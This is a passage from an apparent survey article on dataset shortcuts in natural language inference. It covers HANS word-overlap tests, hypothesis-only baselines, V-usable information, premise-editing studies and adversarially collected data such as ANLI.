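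The single run in the original HANS paper, which scored 0% on swaps, was therefore at the bottom of a wide range. The same architecture, pretraining and data can produce a model that ignores word order on these pairs or one that usually takes it into account, and it is almost impossible to tell which from accuracy on MultiNLI.

Later work suggests that training runs that follow the overlap heuristic and runs that generalise better reach distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the two kinds of run in separate valleys of the loss landscape, where height represents error and training moves downhill. McCoy, Min and Linzen think that a neural network with few built-in assumptions can reach many such solutions and isn't biased towards any one of them, and that more consistent results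 may require models with stronger assumptions about how sentences work.

Comparisons on HANS therefore need several runs of each model. A 20-point gain in BERT's score on the swaps may come from a lucky random initialization rather than the method being tested.

### Tests that change a few words

HANS holds the overlap at 100% and varies whether the hypothesis follows. Naik and colleagues did roughly the opposite in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018). They added "and true is true" to MultiNLI's hypotheses, which lowers the overlap without changing the correct label. A model that relies on overlap should then miss more entailments. McCoy and colleagues note that the results were further evidence of an overlap heuristic. But the added phrase is very odd, so it could confuse a model for other reasons.

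In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018), Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg wrote sentence pairs that differ by a single word, so the overlap is high. For instance, "A woman is playing a guitar" would contradict "A woman is playing a trumpet" but entail "A woman is playing an instrument", although the overlap is practically the same. Models trained on SNLI did much worse on these pairs than on the SNLI test set, even though the sentences were simpler.

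The three tests reveal different weaknesses. A model can fail the guitar example because it doesn't know that guitars and trumpets are different instruments, even if it never relies on shared words. Missing vocabulary can't explain a failure on "The doctors visited the lawyer", because both sentences contain the same words.

### Fine-tuned models in 2025 and 2026

Fine-tuned BERT has not improved in recent tests. For *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), Min, Yang and Wein trained it on MultiNLI ten times. It averaged 52% accuracy on HANS and answered "entailment" to 94.7% of the pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) got a similar result from three runs, and also tested RoBERTa.

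Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two larger language models on only 1,000 MultiNLI pairs. The table shows both studies' results for ordinary fine-tuning and omits their results with debiasing methods. For BERT and RoBERTa, the last column is the average over the three heuristics.

| Model | Study | HANS overall | HANS, not entailed |
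|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Ravuru and Srivastava | 52.4% | 5.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | Ravuru and Srivastava | 74.5% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gao and colleagues | 69.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Gao and colleagues | 72.2% | 45.1% |

RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture as BERT but much more pretraining, so its higher score suggests that pretraining matters too, along with MultiNLI and the architecture. The improvement was uneven, with RoBERTa scoring 81% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, 41% on constituents and 30% on subsequences. It usually rejected entailment when two nouns had swapped places, but it still tended to predict entailment when the hypothesis was an unbroken string of words from the premise.

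Llama and Qwen scored 92–93% on MultiNLI with neutral and contradiction merged, and at least 99% on HANS's entailed pairs. On the non-entailed pairs, both scored below 50%, which is chance level. A random sample of 1,000 MultiNLI pairs contains only about six with complete word overlap, so these models can hardly have learned the heuristic from such pairs alone. They may have learned it from pairs with partial overlap, or already tended towards it before fine-tuning.

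### Prompted and reasoning models

Prompted language models can do considerably better. Min and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 82% on HANS without any solved examples in the prompt. Even if it got all the entailed pairs right, it must have got at least 64% of the non-entailed pairs right. This is better than any fine-tuned model in the table, but GPT-4o is also far more capable, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning causes the heuristics.

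GPT-4o scored 91% on MultiNLI in the same study, so HANS was still the harder test for it. (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis got a much lower MultiNLI score from the same model, so differences of this size between studies may come from the set-up.)

Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a diagram of each sentence's meaning along with the text. Its accuracy on HANS rose to 87%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell to 75%. They found that the diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences and made the model answer "not entailed" more often. A higher HANS score can therefore come from a bias toward answering "not entailed". Results on MultiNLI, or on the half of HANS where the correct answer is "entailed", help to rule this out.

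Small prompted models can still be close to chance. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% accuracy for Gemma 3 1B with solved examples in the prompt. It also reports that accuracy rose to 54.9% after amplifying the parts of the network that connect distant words, such as "athlete" and "admired" in "the athlete who the judges admired". The gain is small, and without separate scores for the two labels, we can't tell whether it partly comes from the model answering "not entailed" more often.

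HANS has been public since 2019, so a language model might have seen its answers in training. Madaan and colleagues searched the training data of two Llama-style models for sequences from HANS and found almost none. Their check covers only those two models, but it makes memorisation a less likely explanation for high scores in general.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) gives some indication of how models do on a related test when they reason step by step before answering. Its questions are about sentences with nested clauses, where a reader also has to work out which noun goes with which verb. On hard questions about very complex sentences, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% when the sentences were plausible and from 15.6% to 60.8% when they were not. Even with reasoning, Claude made many errors on these sentences, which are far more complex than those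 in HANS.

### Do the results carry over to ordinary text?

One might object that a model's mistakes on HANS only show how it handles strange input. Hardly anyone would write "The lawyer by the actor ran" or "The senators paid in the office danced," and a training set of government reports and telephone conversations contains few sentences like these.

The sentences' unfamiliarity alone can't explain the pattern of mistakes, because the entailed pairs come from equally artificial templates and the models got nearly all of them right. But models might rely on shared words only when a sentence is strange, and use better methods on ordinary text. Testing this requires sentences that people wrote for purposes other than testing models.

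Nie and colleagues' swapped SNLI captions, which misled models in the same way, are a step in that direction because only the hypotheses were artificial. Ravuru and Srivastava went further by having GPT-4o reword ordinary MultiNLI pairs so that the two sentences shared fewer words but kept the same relationship. A second language model checked the label of each pair. They then measured how much the rewording changed the probability that BERT and RoBERTa gave to entailment.

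For all three measures of overlap, the probability fell by more than three percentage points on average in both models. The models therefore appear to use overlap on ordinary text too. The evidence is not conclusive, because a human reviewer found that only 45 of 50 sampled rewordings clearly kept the original label. Pairs with fewer shared words also require the reader to recognise more paraphrases, so some loss of confidence is reasonable.

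*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that a prompted model, Qwen2.5-72B, tended to do worse on inferences about metaphors when the two sentences shared less wording. Accuracy also tended to be lower on longer sentences, so here too the effect of overlap is hard to separate from that of general difficulty.

A low HANS score is a poor guide to how often a model will be wrong in practice, because pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic are rare in text like MultiNLI's. For the same reason, MultiNLI's test score doesn't show whether a model relies on the heuristic. McCoy and colleagues chose templates because they can supply thousands of such pairs while controlling vocabulary and plausibility, which no manageable sample of ordinary text could do.

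## What does the success or failure of a shortcut baseline prove?

fastText labels two thirds of SNLI correctly from the hypotheses alone, which shows that the hypotheses contain clues to the labels. Whether models trained on SNLI use the same clues, and whether they can draw inferences, are separate questions that each need their own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
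| A shortcut can partly solve the dataset. | A program limited to the shortcut beats the majority baseline. |
| A particular model uses the shortcut. | The model keeps following the clue after someone changes the pair so that the clue suggests the wrong label. |
| The model can't do the inference. | The model fails where the shortcut is no help, and researchers have ruled out other reasons for the failure. |

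Román Jaimes concluded from a hypothesis-only score of 61.6% that the clues in SNLI let a model "shortcut the reasoning process". The clues do make this possible, but the score came from a separate copy of ELECTRA-Small that was given only hypotheses, so it doesn't show how the copy trained on both sentences reached 89.4%.

### A low baseline score can hide a shortcut

A high hypothesis-only score is good evidence that the hypotheses contain clues to the labels, but a low score is much weaker evidence that a dataset has no shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by building two datasets with trivial shortcuts that a hypothesis-only classifier can't detect.

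For the first, they made three copies of every SNLI pair, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. For example, one pair has the premise "Entailment", the hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" and the label entailment. Each hypothesis appears three times with three different labels, so a hypothesis-only classifier can't exceed 33.3% accuracy. A model that also uses the premise can get every pair right by copying it.

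A premise-only classifier would expose this trick immediately, so the second dataset splits the clue between the two sentences. Each premise begins with one of the code words A, C and E, and each hypothesis with one of B, D and F. The combination determines the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
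| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a classifier given only the A in the premise or only the B in the hypothesis still has three equally likely labels to choose from. A classifier given both code words can look up the label. The pair "A Animals are running" and "B Animals are outdoors" must be labeled entailment, whatever the rest of the sentences mean.

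This dataset still contains SNLI's ordinary clues, because the code words are added to the original sentences. Feng and colleagues therefore also describe a version that contains only the nine combinations. A classifier that sees only one of the code words cannot beat chance on this version, even if it is trained and tested on the same data.

Some naturally occurring shortcuts, such as word overlap, need both sentences, so a hypothesis-only classifier can't detect them. Chomphooyod and colleagues inferred from low hypothesis-only scores that SEA-NLI requires a model to reason over both sentences. This doesn't follow, even if the hypotheses contain no clues, because a model could still use a shortcut that compares the two sentences without reasoning about them.

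Feng and colleagues then looked for a shortcut of this kind in SNLI itself. Their BERT classifier scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. They trained another version on the hypothesis plus a single word from the premise, its last noun, and this version scored 74.6%. The hypothesis-only classifier had failed on 29.9% of the pairs, so the extra 4.5 points amount to solving 15% of the pairs it found hard. (This is a net figure, since the extra word may also have turned some correct answers into wrong ones.)

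In one of these pairs, the premise describes a young boy smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The hypothesis-only classifier answered "entailment", but when it was also given the word "camera" from the premise, it correctly answered "contradiction". The most similar training examples were contradictions that also had captions ending in "camera" and hypotheses about a crying child. Several were contradictions because the child in the caption was smiling. A person who saw only the word "camera" from the premise would have little reason to choose that label.

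Feng and colleagues call the last noun an artifact because it looks useless to humans. This reasoning is less convincing for their other example, in which the word "train" helps the classifier accept the hypothesis that a boy is playing with toys. A small boy's train is quite likely to be a toy, so the word provides some real evidence. The 15% probably includes both quirks of the captions and real evidence from the premise. Either way, the hypothesis-only baseline missed a pattern that a classifier can exploit when given one more word.

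### Measuring clues in bits

Accuracy is a fairly crude measure of how much a reduced input reveals about the label, because it ignores confidence. A prediction counts as correct whether the classifier gives the right label a probability of 99% or only 40%, with 30% for each of the other two. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) uses a measure that takes confidence into account and builds on work by Xu and colleagues.

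V-usable information is the information about the label that a family of models, V, can extract from the input. V might be all the versions of BERT that fine-tuning could produce. Encrypting every sentence in SNLI would destroy no information in the classical sense, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But the labels would be much harder for BERT to predict, so the BERT-usable information would fall.

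The calculation starts from surprise. If a model gives the correct label a probability of *p*, its surprise is −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. That is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for a half and 2 bits for a quarter. Let *Y* be the label, *X* the input and ∅ an empty input. Then

H<sub>V</sub>(Y) = the lowest average of −log<sub>2</sub> f\[∅\](Y) that any model f in V can achieve,

H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log<sub>2</sub> f\[X\](Y) that any model f in V can achieve,

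I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X).

V-usable information is how much the input reduces the model's average surprise. To estimate it, researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on the real inputs and another on empty ones, then compare their average surprise on test data.

The same subtraction for a single example gives its pointwise V-information, or PVI. If g is the copy trained on empty inputs and g′ the copy trained on real ones, an example with input *x* and label *y* has

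PVI(x → y) = −log<sub>2</sub> g\[∅\](y) + log<sub>2</sub> g′\[x\](y).

The average PVI over the test set is the estimate of the V-usable information.

Suppose a test set has four pairs, and the three labels are equally common in the data. A model that sees no input does best by giving each label a probability of 1/3, so its surprisal on every pair is log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.585 bits. The probabilities in this table are invented.

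| Pair | Probability of correct label, hypothesis only | PVI | Probability of correct label, both sentences | PVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.74 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Average | | 0.42 | | 1.31 |

For the first pair, the hypothesis reduces the surprise by 1.26 bits, from 1.585 to 0.32. The fourth pair has a negative PVI because its hypothesis is misleading and makes the model give the correct label a lower probability than it would without the hypothesis. On average, the hypothesis provides 0.42 bits, about a third of the 1.31 bits that the premise and hypothesis provide together. The maximum for three equally common labels is 1.585 bits.

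Ethayarajh and colleagues applied this method to SNLI by fine-tuning BERT on several reduced versions of the data. The shuffled version puts the words in random order. The overlap version hides every word that doesn't occur in both sentences. For example, when the premise describes two girls kissing a man on the cheeks and the hypothesis is "Two girls kiss," only "Two girls" is left in each. The table gives the average PVI in bits. The last column is the simple average of the values for the three labels, which are about equally common.

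| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 | 1.19 |
| Both, shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 | 1.11 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.57 |
| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 | 0.00 |
| Overlapping words only | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 | 0.30 |

The hypothesis alone provides 0.57 bits of information about the label, almost half of the 1.19 bits that both sentences provide together. The premise alone provides none, because SNLI's workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for the same caption. But the premise adds about 0.62 bits for a model that already has the hypothesis. The nine code-word combinations are the extreme case, since each code word provides 0 bits by itself and the two together provide the full 1.585.

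BERT loses only about 6% of the information when the words are shuffled, so SNLI hardly requires word order. An ordinary fine-tuned BERT may still use word order, though. Each row of the table comes from a different copy of BERT, trained on that kind of input, so the table shows how much information BERT can extract from each kind of input, not how any one copy uses a normal pair.

The figures also depend on the model family. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the experiment with T5-base, which produces its answer as text. They found 0.969 bits in the whole input and 0.289 bits, or 30% of that, in the overlapping words, compared with 25% for BERT. They also turn such measurements into tests that a dataset passes or fails. SNLI clearly fails the test that allows the overlapping words to provide no more than 0.01 bits. This limit is very strict, because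 a sentence that follows from another often repeats some of its words in ordinary text too.

### Easy and hard subsets

To show that a particular model uses a shortcut, we have to look at that model's answers. Gururangan and colleagues did this by splitting each test set in two. The pairs that fastText labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone became the easy subset, and the rest the hard subset. They then trained three models, including the decomposable attention model (DAM), on the ordinary training sets, using both the premise and the hypothesis, and compared their accuracy on the two subsets. The MultiNLI figures are for familiar genres, and those for new genres are very similar.

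| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The overall score is the average of the scores on the two subsets, weighted by their size. SNLI's hard subset contains 3,261 of the 9,824 test pairs, or 33%. For DAM this gives 0.67 × 92.4 + 0.33 × 69.4 = 84.8, which matches the reported 84.7% apart from rounding.

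Gururangan and colleagues attribute most of the models' success to the easy pairs and conclude that the models "rely heavily" on artifacts. Easy pairs account for 73% of DAM's correct answers on SNLI, but this proves little, because they make up 67% of the test set and would therefore account for 67% of even a perfect model's correct answers.

The gap between the subsets is better evidence. A model that simply copied fastText would score 100% on the easy pairs and 0% on the hard ones, and DAM is a long way from that. Suppose that DAM followed fastText's clues on a random share of the pairs and was equally accurate on the others in both subsets. To produce its SNLI scores, it would have to follow the clues on 23% of the pairs and get 90% of the others right. So even if the clues explained the entire gap, most of DAM's answers would have to come from somewhere else. (They could still come from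 other shortcuts, such as word overlap.)

### Why the gap is only suggestive

The clues may not explain the entire gap, because the hard pairs could be harder for other reasons. Some may have the wrong gold label, in which case a model loses credit for a sensible answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues list the ten SNLI test pairs with the lowest PVI for BERT, and some of them look mislabelled. In one, the premise describes an Asian woman laughing, the hypothesis is "The woman is not laughing", and the gold label is entailment.

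Other pairs on the list have reasonable labels. "A woman in a striped shirt holds an infant" and "A person is watching TV" are labelled neutral, since she could be doing both. BERT gave the neutral label a probability of roughly 1 in 2,300. Mentions of television are a common sign of contradiction in SNLI, so this shortcut may well have caused the error. A list of the hardest pairs can therefore include both annotator errors and model errors caused by shortcuts.

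However, wrong labels don't seem to explain the gap on SNLI. In *Grounded Textual Entailment*, Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018) checked 527 test pairs by hand, 176 of them from the hard subset. They rejected 7% of the entailment labels, 16% of the contradiction labels and 2% of the neutral labels in the whole sample, compared with 6%, 10% and 1% in the hard subset. The two sets also contained similar kinds of inference. For example, the hypothesis added a new detail in 32% of the pairs in both. The sample of hard pairs is small, but these findings support Gururangan and colleagues' interpretation of their results.

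The problem is more serious when a stronger model selects the hard pairs. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered SNLI and MultiNLI with 18 pretrained models that read both sentences. They trained many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations, removed the pairs that most classifiers got right, and repeated this on the rest. Most models scored 80–90% on the full MultiNLI development set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

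When a stronger model did the filtering, the original annotators had agreed less on the pairs that remained. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these pairs were truly difficult, ambiguous or simply mislabelled. (*MERGE* likewise found high disagreement among annotators on 66% of the problems that every model it tested got wrong.) The ranking of the models also changed with the filter, and nearly every model fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model. A low score on a filtered test set may therefore mean only that a model resembles the one used to filter it.

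Gururangan and colleagues point out that filtering also creates new clues. Suppose that 100 hypotheses contain "nobody" and 93 of them are contradictions. A hypothesis-only classifier will label all 100 as contradictions, so the 93 it gets right go into the easy subset and the 7 it gets wrong go into the hard one. This reverses the clue in the hard subset, where "nobody" reliably indicates that a pair is not a contradiction. A model that treats "nobody" as mild evidence for contradiction does worse there than it would on pairs where the word carried no information.

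The easy subset also has some value, because many of its pairs involve real knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. A model may get such a pair right by inference even though fastText got it right from the word "animal".

Testing a model that hasn't been fine-tuned on the dataset can help estimate how much of the gap comes from difficulty. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis split MultiNLI with a similar classifier and found that OLMo 3 32B, which they only prompted, scored 93.6% on the easy pairs and 87.4% on the hard ones. Its gap was 6.2 points, compared with 23.5 for DIIN. This suggests that the fine-tuned models of 2018 relied on the clues, although OLMo is also much stronger and may have learned some of the same associations from web text.

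### Changing the premise while keeping the clue

A more direct test is to edit the premise so that the correct label changes while the hypothesis stays the same. A model that relies on clues in the hypothesis should keep giving its old answer, which is now wrong. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) ran this test on RoBERTa in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*.

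A person learning a task from examples that contain giveaways has to use the giveaways if part of each example is hidden. If the whole example is visible, the person may still learn to do the task properly. A hypothesis-only classifier is in the first situation and a full-input model is in the second, so the classifier's success doesn't show how the full-input model works.

Their RoBERTa scored 70% on SNLI with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. To find pairs likely to contain strong clues, they selected test pairs that either the hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly. The bag-of-words model was a version of fastText that read both sentences and used sequences of up to four words.

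One researcher then rewrote the premises of 300 pairs by hand, 50 for each of the six possible changes of label. The other researcher labelled the new pairs without seeing the old or intended labels, and the researchers' agreement was 0.78, where 1 is perfect.

For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a caption about a girl walking an ox in a lush green field. In the new premise, the girl sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis. In another pair, the hypothesis "A girl debates eating at a certain restaurant" was neutral when the premise described a girl looking at a restaurant building. It becomes a contradiction when the new premise says she enjoys some food at her favourite restaurant.

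The researchers tested the full-input RoBERTa on the new pairs without any further training.

| Original label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

RoBERTa averaged 73% on pairs whose premises had been edited to change the correct label. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer before and after the edit, so it would fail on every pair that it had previously labelled correctly. RoBERTa clearly used the premise on most of these pairs, even though its training set was full of clues. The bag-of-words model scored 16%, well below chance, presumably because it often kept the original label.

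RoBERTa's 73% is still 18 points below its score on the ordinary test set. Its weakest result, 42%, is for neutral pairs that became entailments, where it often continued to answer "neutral". Clues in the hypothesis may be the cause, since neutral hypotheses often contain a telltale adjective or purpose. But these hypotheses also tend to contain more details, and a model has to find support for all of them in the new premise before it can answer "entailment". With only 50 pairs per change, differences of about ten points may be due to chance, but 42% is clearly lower than the other results.

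Srikanth and Rudinger got similar results on a related task, in which a third sentence makes an uncertain hypothesis more or less likely. If a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, for instance, learning that he is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is eating. A RoBERTa model given only the third sentence was right 65% of the time. After the researchers edited 300 hypotheses to reverse the answer, the model given all three sentences was right on about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

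They do not conclude that RoBERTa reasons. Using the whole input is necessary for inference but not sufficient, and RoBERTa could be combining the two sentences in a crude way, such as by relying on word overlap. A premise rewritten to entail a hypothesis may well share more words with it, which could help explain the 90% for contradictions that became entailments. The bag-of-words model's low score doesn't rule this out, because fastText adds up the evidence from separate words and phrases and has no feature for a word that occurs in both sentences. RoBERTa has trouble on HANS, which tests for this kind of shortcut.

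### When failure means that a model can't do the inference

A model that fails when its shortcut stops working may be unable to do the inference, or it may never have had a reason to learn it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They take a model that fails on a special test set, train it further on a small number of similar examples, and test it again on both the special set and the original benchmark. If it now does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety. If nothing changes, the weakness probably lies in the model.

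"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" (Liu et al., 2019) fine-tuned ESIM and the decomposable attention model on small numbers of examples from five of the stress tests by Naik and colleagues. When the test added "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to the hypotheses, 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI's training set, were enough to close over 90% of the gap between ESIM's accuracy on the original test set and on the stress test. Extra examples with spelling errors barely helped either model, and a version of ESIM that could read individual letters did no better.

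Quick improvement doesn't prove that a model has learned the inference, though. On a test of numerical reasoning, training on 100 examples closed the whole gap for ESIM but lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs, and the test set also had a shortcut. Of its hypotheses, 35% contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral. A program with three rules based on such patterns scored over 80%. Similarly, a model may learn to ignore "and true is true" without relying any less on word overlap elsewhere.

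Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe the general problem as a difference between performance and competence. A student can pass an exam by cheating, without knowing the subject, or know the subject and fail from nerves. Millière and Rathkopf argue that language model researchers usually consider only the first possibility.

The format of a test can affect how well a language model does on it. For example, researchers can ask a model which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is better English, or they can check which sentence it assigns a higher probability. Millière and Rathkopf cite a study by Hu and Frank in which checking probabilities often gave better results. The model has the same grasp of grammar in both cases, but asking also requires it to answer a question about grammar. Similarly, some base models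 did poorly on several NLI benchmarks until they were given one solved example, so their initial failure was not good evidence that they couldn't do the inference.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a method just because humans don't use it. The test is whether it works on new cases. A program that adds numbers by an unfamiliar procedure can pass this test, but one that has memorised a table of sums fails on any sum outside the table. By this standard, answering "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains "nobody" is a bad rule, not because people don't think that way, but because it gives the wrong answer when the premise is "The street is empty" and the hypothesis is "Nobody is in the street", which the premise entails.

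A model can also use a shortcut that it doesn't need. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models on 148 new pairs whose hypotheses were written to avoid the best-known clues. The models labelled 93–98% of them correctly. But when the researchers deleted all the nouns, the models' accuracy fell less on new pairs written in MultiNLI's style than on the pairs that avoided the clues, which suggests that the models used the clues where they were available.

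## Can the shortcuts be removed from the data or trained out of the model?

A fine-tuned model picks up clues like "nobody" and "sleeping" because they help it get the right answers in training. Some researchers have tried to remove the clues from the data by changing how people write the sentences, deleting pairs that are too easy, or adding pairs that contradict the clues. Others keep the data and change the training so that a model gains less from using the clues.

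### Paying people to fool a model

SNLI's workers had no reason to avoid an obvious hypothesis. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave workers a reason by paying a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled a model and passed a check by other people. Their dataset, ANLI for short, has about 163,000 training pairs. Each worker received a short passage as the premise, together with a target label, and followed these steps:

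1. Write a hypothesis that fits the label, and see what probability the model gives to each label.
2. If the model picks the target label, try again, up to 5 times in the first round of collection and 10 times in later rounds.
3. If the model picks another label, explain why it may have gone wrong. Two other workers then check the target label, and a third decides if they disagree.

One passage explains that people use melee weapons in hand-to-hand combat, whereas ranged weapons act at a distance. A worker asked to contradict the passage wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labeled it "entailment".

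There were three rounds, each with a stronger model. In the first, workers tried to fool a BERT model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. In the second and third, they tried to fool a group of RoBERTa models that had also trained on the earlier rounds, so tricks that had worked before were less likely to work again. The third round added news, fiction, debates and how-to guides to the Wikipedia passages. The test sets contain only pairs that fooled the model and passed the check, and the three labels are equally common.

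| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only, trained on just SNLI and MultiNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |

The last row shows that a classifier that has learned the old clues from SNLI and MultiNLI does no better than guessing on ANLI. This is to be expected, because the model would rarely have mislabeled a hypothesis with a familiar clue to the right label.

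However, ANLI's hypotheses also contain clues to the label. When the hypothesis-only classifier also trains on ANLI, it scores 9 to 16 points above chance. Nie and colleagues call this poor performance, and it is far below the 71.4% the same classifier gets on SNLI. But by the standard Poliak and colleagues proposed for SNLI, ANLI's hypotheses still reveal too much about the label. One likely reason is that ANLI's format mirrors that of SNLI and MultiNLI, as *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) points out. The writers still know the label before they write the hypothesis.

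In the second and third rounds, giving RoBERTa the premise raises its accuracy by only about two points. Nie and colleagues conclude that the test sets are extremely hard, since the same model does well on SNLI and MultiNLI. The small gain also means that a score of 48.9% on the second round, though well above chance, is almost no evidence of inference.

To check whether models learn the habits of particular writers, Nie and colleagues also kept some workers' pairs out of the training data and used them only for testing. RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the whole test set and 49.7% on these workers' pairs, a difference they call negligible. But a RoBERTa that had not trained on ANLI scored 31.1% and 31.4%, so these pairs were no harder to begin with. The gap appeared only after the model had trained on the other workers' sentences, so a few points of its improvement probably come from learning those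 workers' habits.

Training on ANLI helps with some weaknesses and not others. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a stress test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. ANLI's writers often used numbers and dates to trick models, and about a third of the pairs in the first two rounds depend on them. On the stress test that adds "and true is true" to each hypothesis, accuracy stayed at about 67%.

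### Using sentences that nobody wrote for the task

If writing a sentence for a given label produces clues, one alternative is to find pairs of existing sentences and have people label them. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, compared this with the MultiNLI method on the same budget. They found pairs in two ways. In the first, they searched a large collection of news or Wikipedia text for similar sentences. In the second, they took Wikipedia sentences with a close match in another language, such as German or Japanese, and machine-translated the match into English. Labelling is cheaper than writing, so the budget bought over 6,000 pairs instead of about 3,000.

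The table gives hypothesis-only scores for RoBERTa, trained either on the same kind of data or on a small sample of MultiNLI. Overlap is the number of distinct words the two sentences share, divided by the total number of distinct words across both.

| Source of the hypotheses | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only, same data | Hypothesis only, MultiNLI | Overlap, entailments | Overlap, other pairs |
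|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, news | 38.1% | 47.8% | 46.5% | 24% | 18% |
| Written, Wikipedia | 35.5% | 32.1% | 50.4% | 31% | 23% |
| Matched, news | 44.3% | 38.8% | 33.3% | 47% | 22–23% |
| Matched, Wikipedia | 45.0% | 44.6% | 38.4% | 53% | 30–32% |
| Translated, Wikipedia | 40.5% | 32.4% | 36.2% | 41% | 20–25% |

The classifier that scored 32.1% in the second row failed to learn anything, so its score doesn't show that the written Wikipedia pairs are free of clues. On all five test sets, its score equals the share of contradictions, so it must have answered "contradiction" every time. The classifier trained on MultiNLI got 50.4% on the same hypotheses, so they do contain clues, and much the same ones as MultiNLI's.

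Neither classifier beat the majority baseline on the matched or translated pairs. This is encouraging, but the training sets are small and each test set has only about 230 pairs. The words most strongly linked to contradiction also changed, from "never" and "no" in the written pairs to accidental ones like "census" in the matched Wikipedia pairs.

But word overlap is a stronger shortcut in the matched and translated pairs. Overlap there is roughly 20 points higher for entailments than for the rest, compared with only 5 to 8 points in the written pairs. When two sentences come from different articles, one usually follows from the other only if they say nearly the same thing. The new methods therefore weakened the clues in the hypothesis but strengthened the overlap shortcut, which HANS tests for.

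The automatically paired data was also worse for training. RoBERTa averaged 56.6% over nine test sets after training on the written news pairs and 52.8% after training on the matched ones, though for Wikipedia the averages were nearly the same (53.6% and 53.8%). When Vania and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each dataset before training it on other language tasks, it lost about four or five points with the matched and translated pairs and almost nothing with the written ones. They conclude that having crowdworkers write the examples is still the best known option. In 2020, Bowman and colleagues tried four changes to the writing task, and none produced better data.

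### Asking a language model to write the hypotheses

Vania and colleagues say that a large language model could write pairs from scratch, but warn that this might add biases that are hard to diagnose. Proebsting and Poliak's results support the warning. They collected hypotheses from GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, and BERT could label 86–96% of them correctly without the premise, compared with 72% of the human-written ones.

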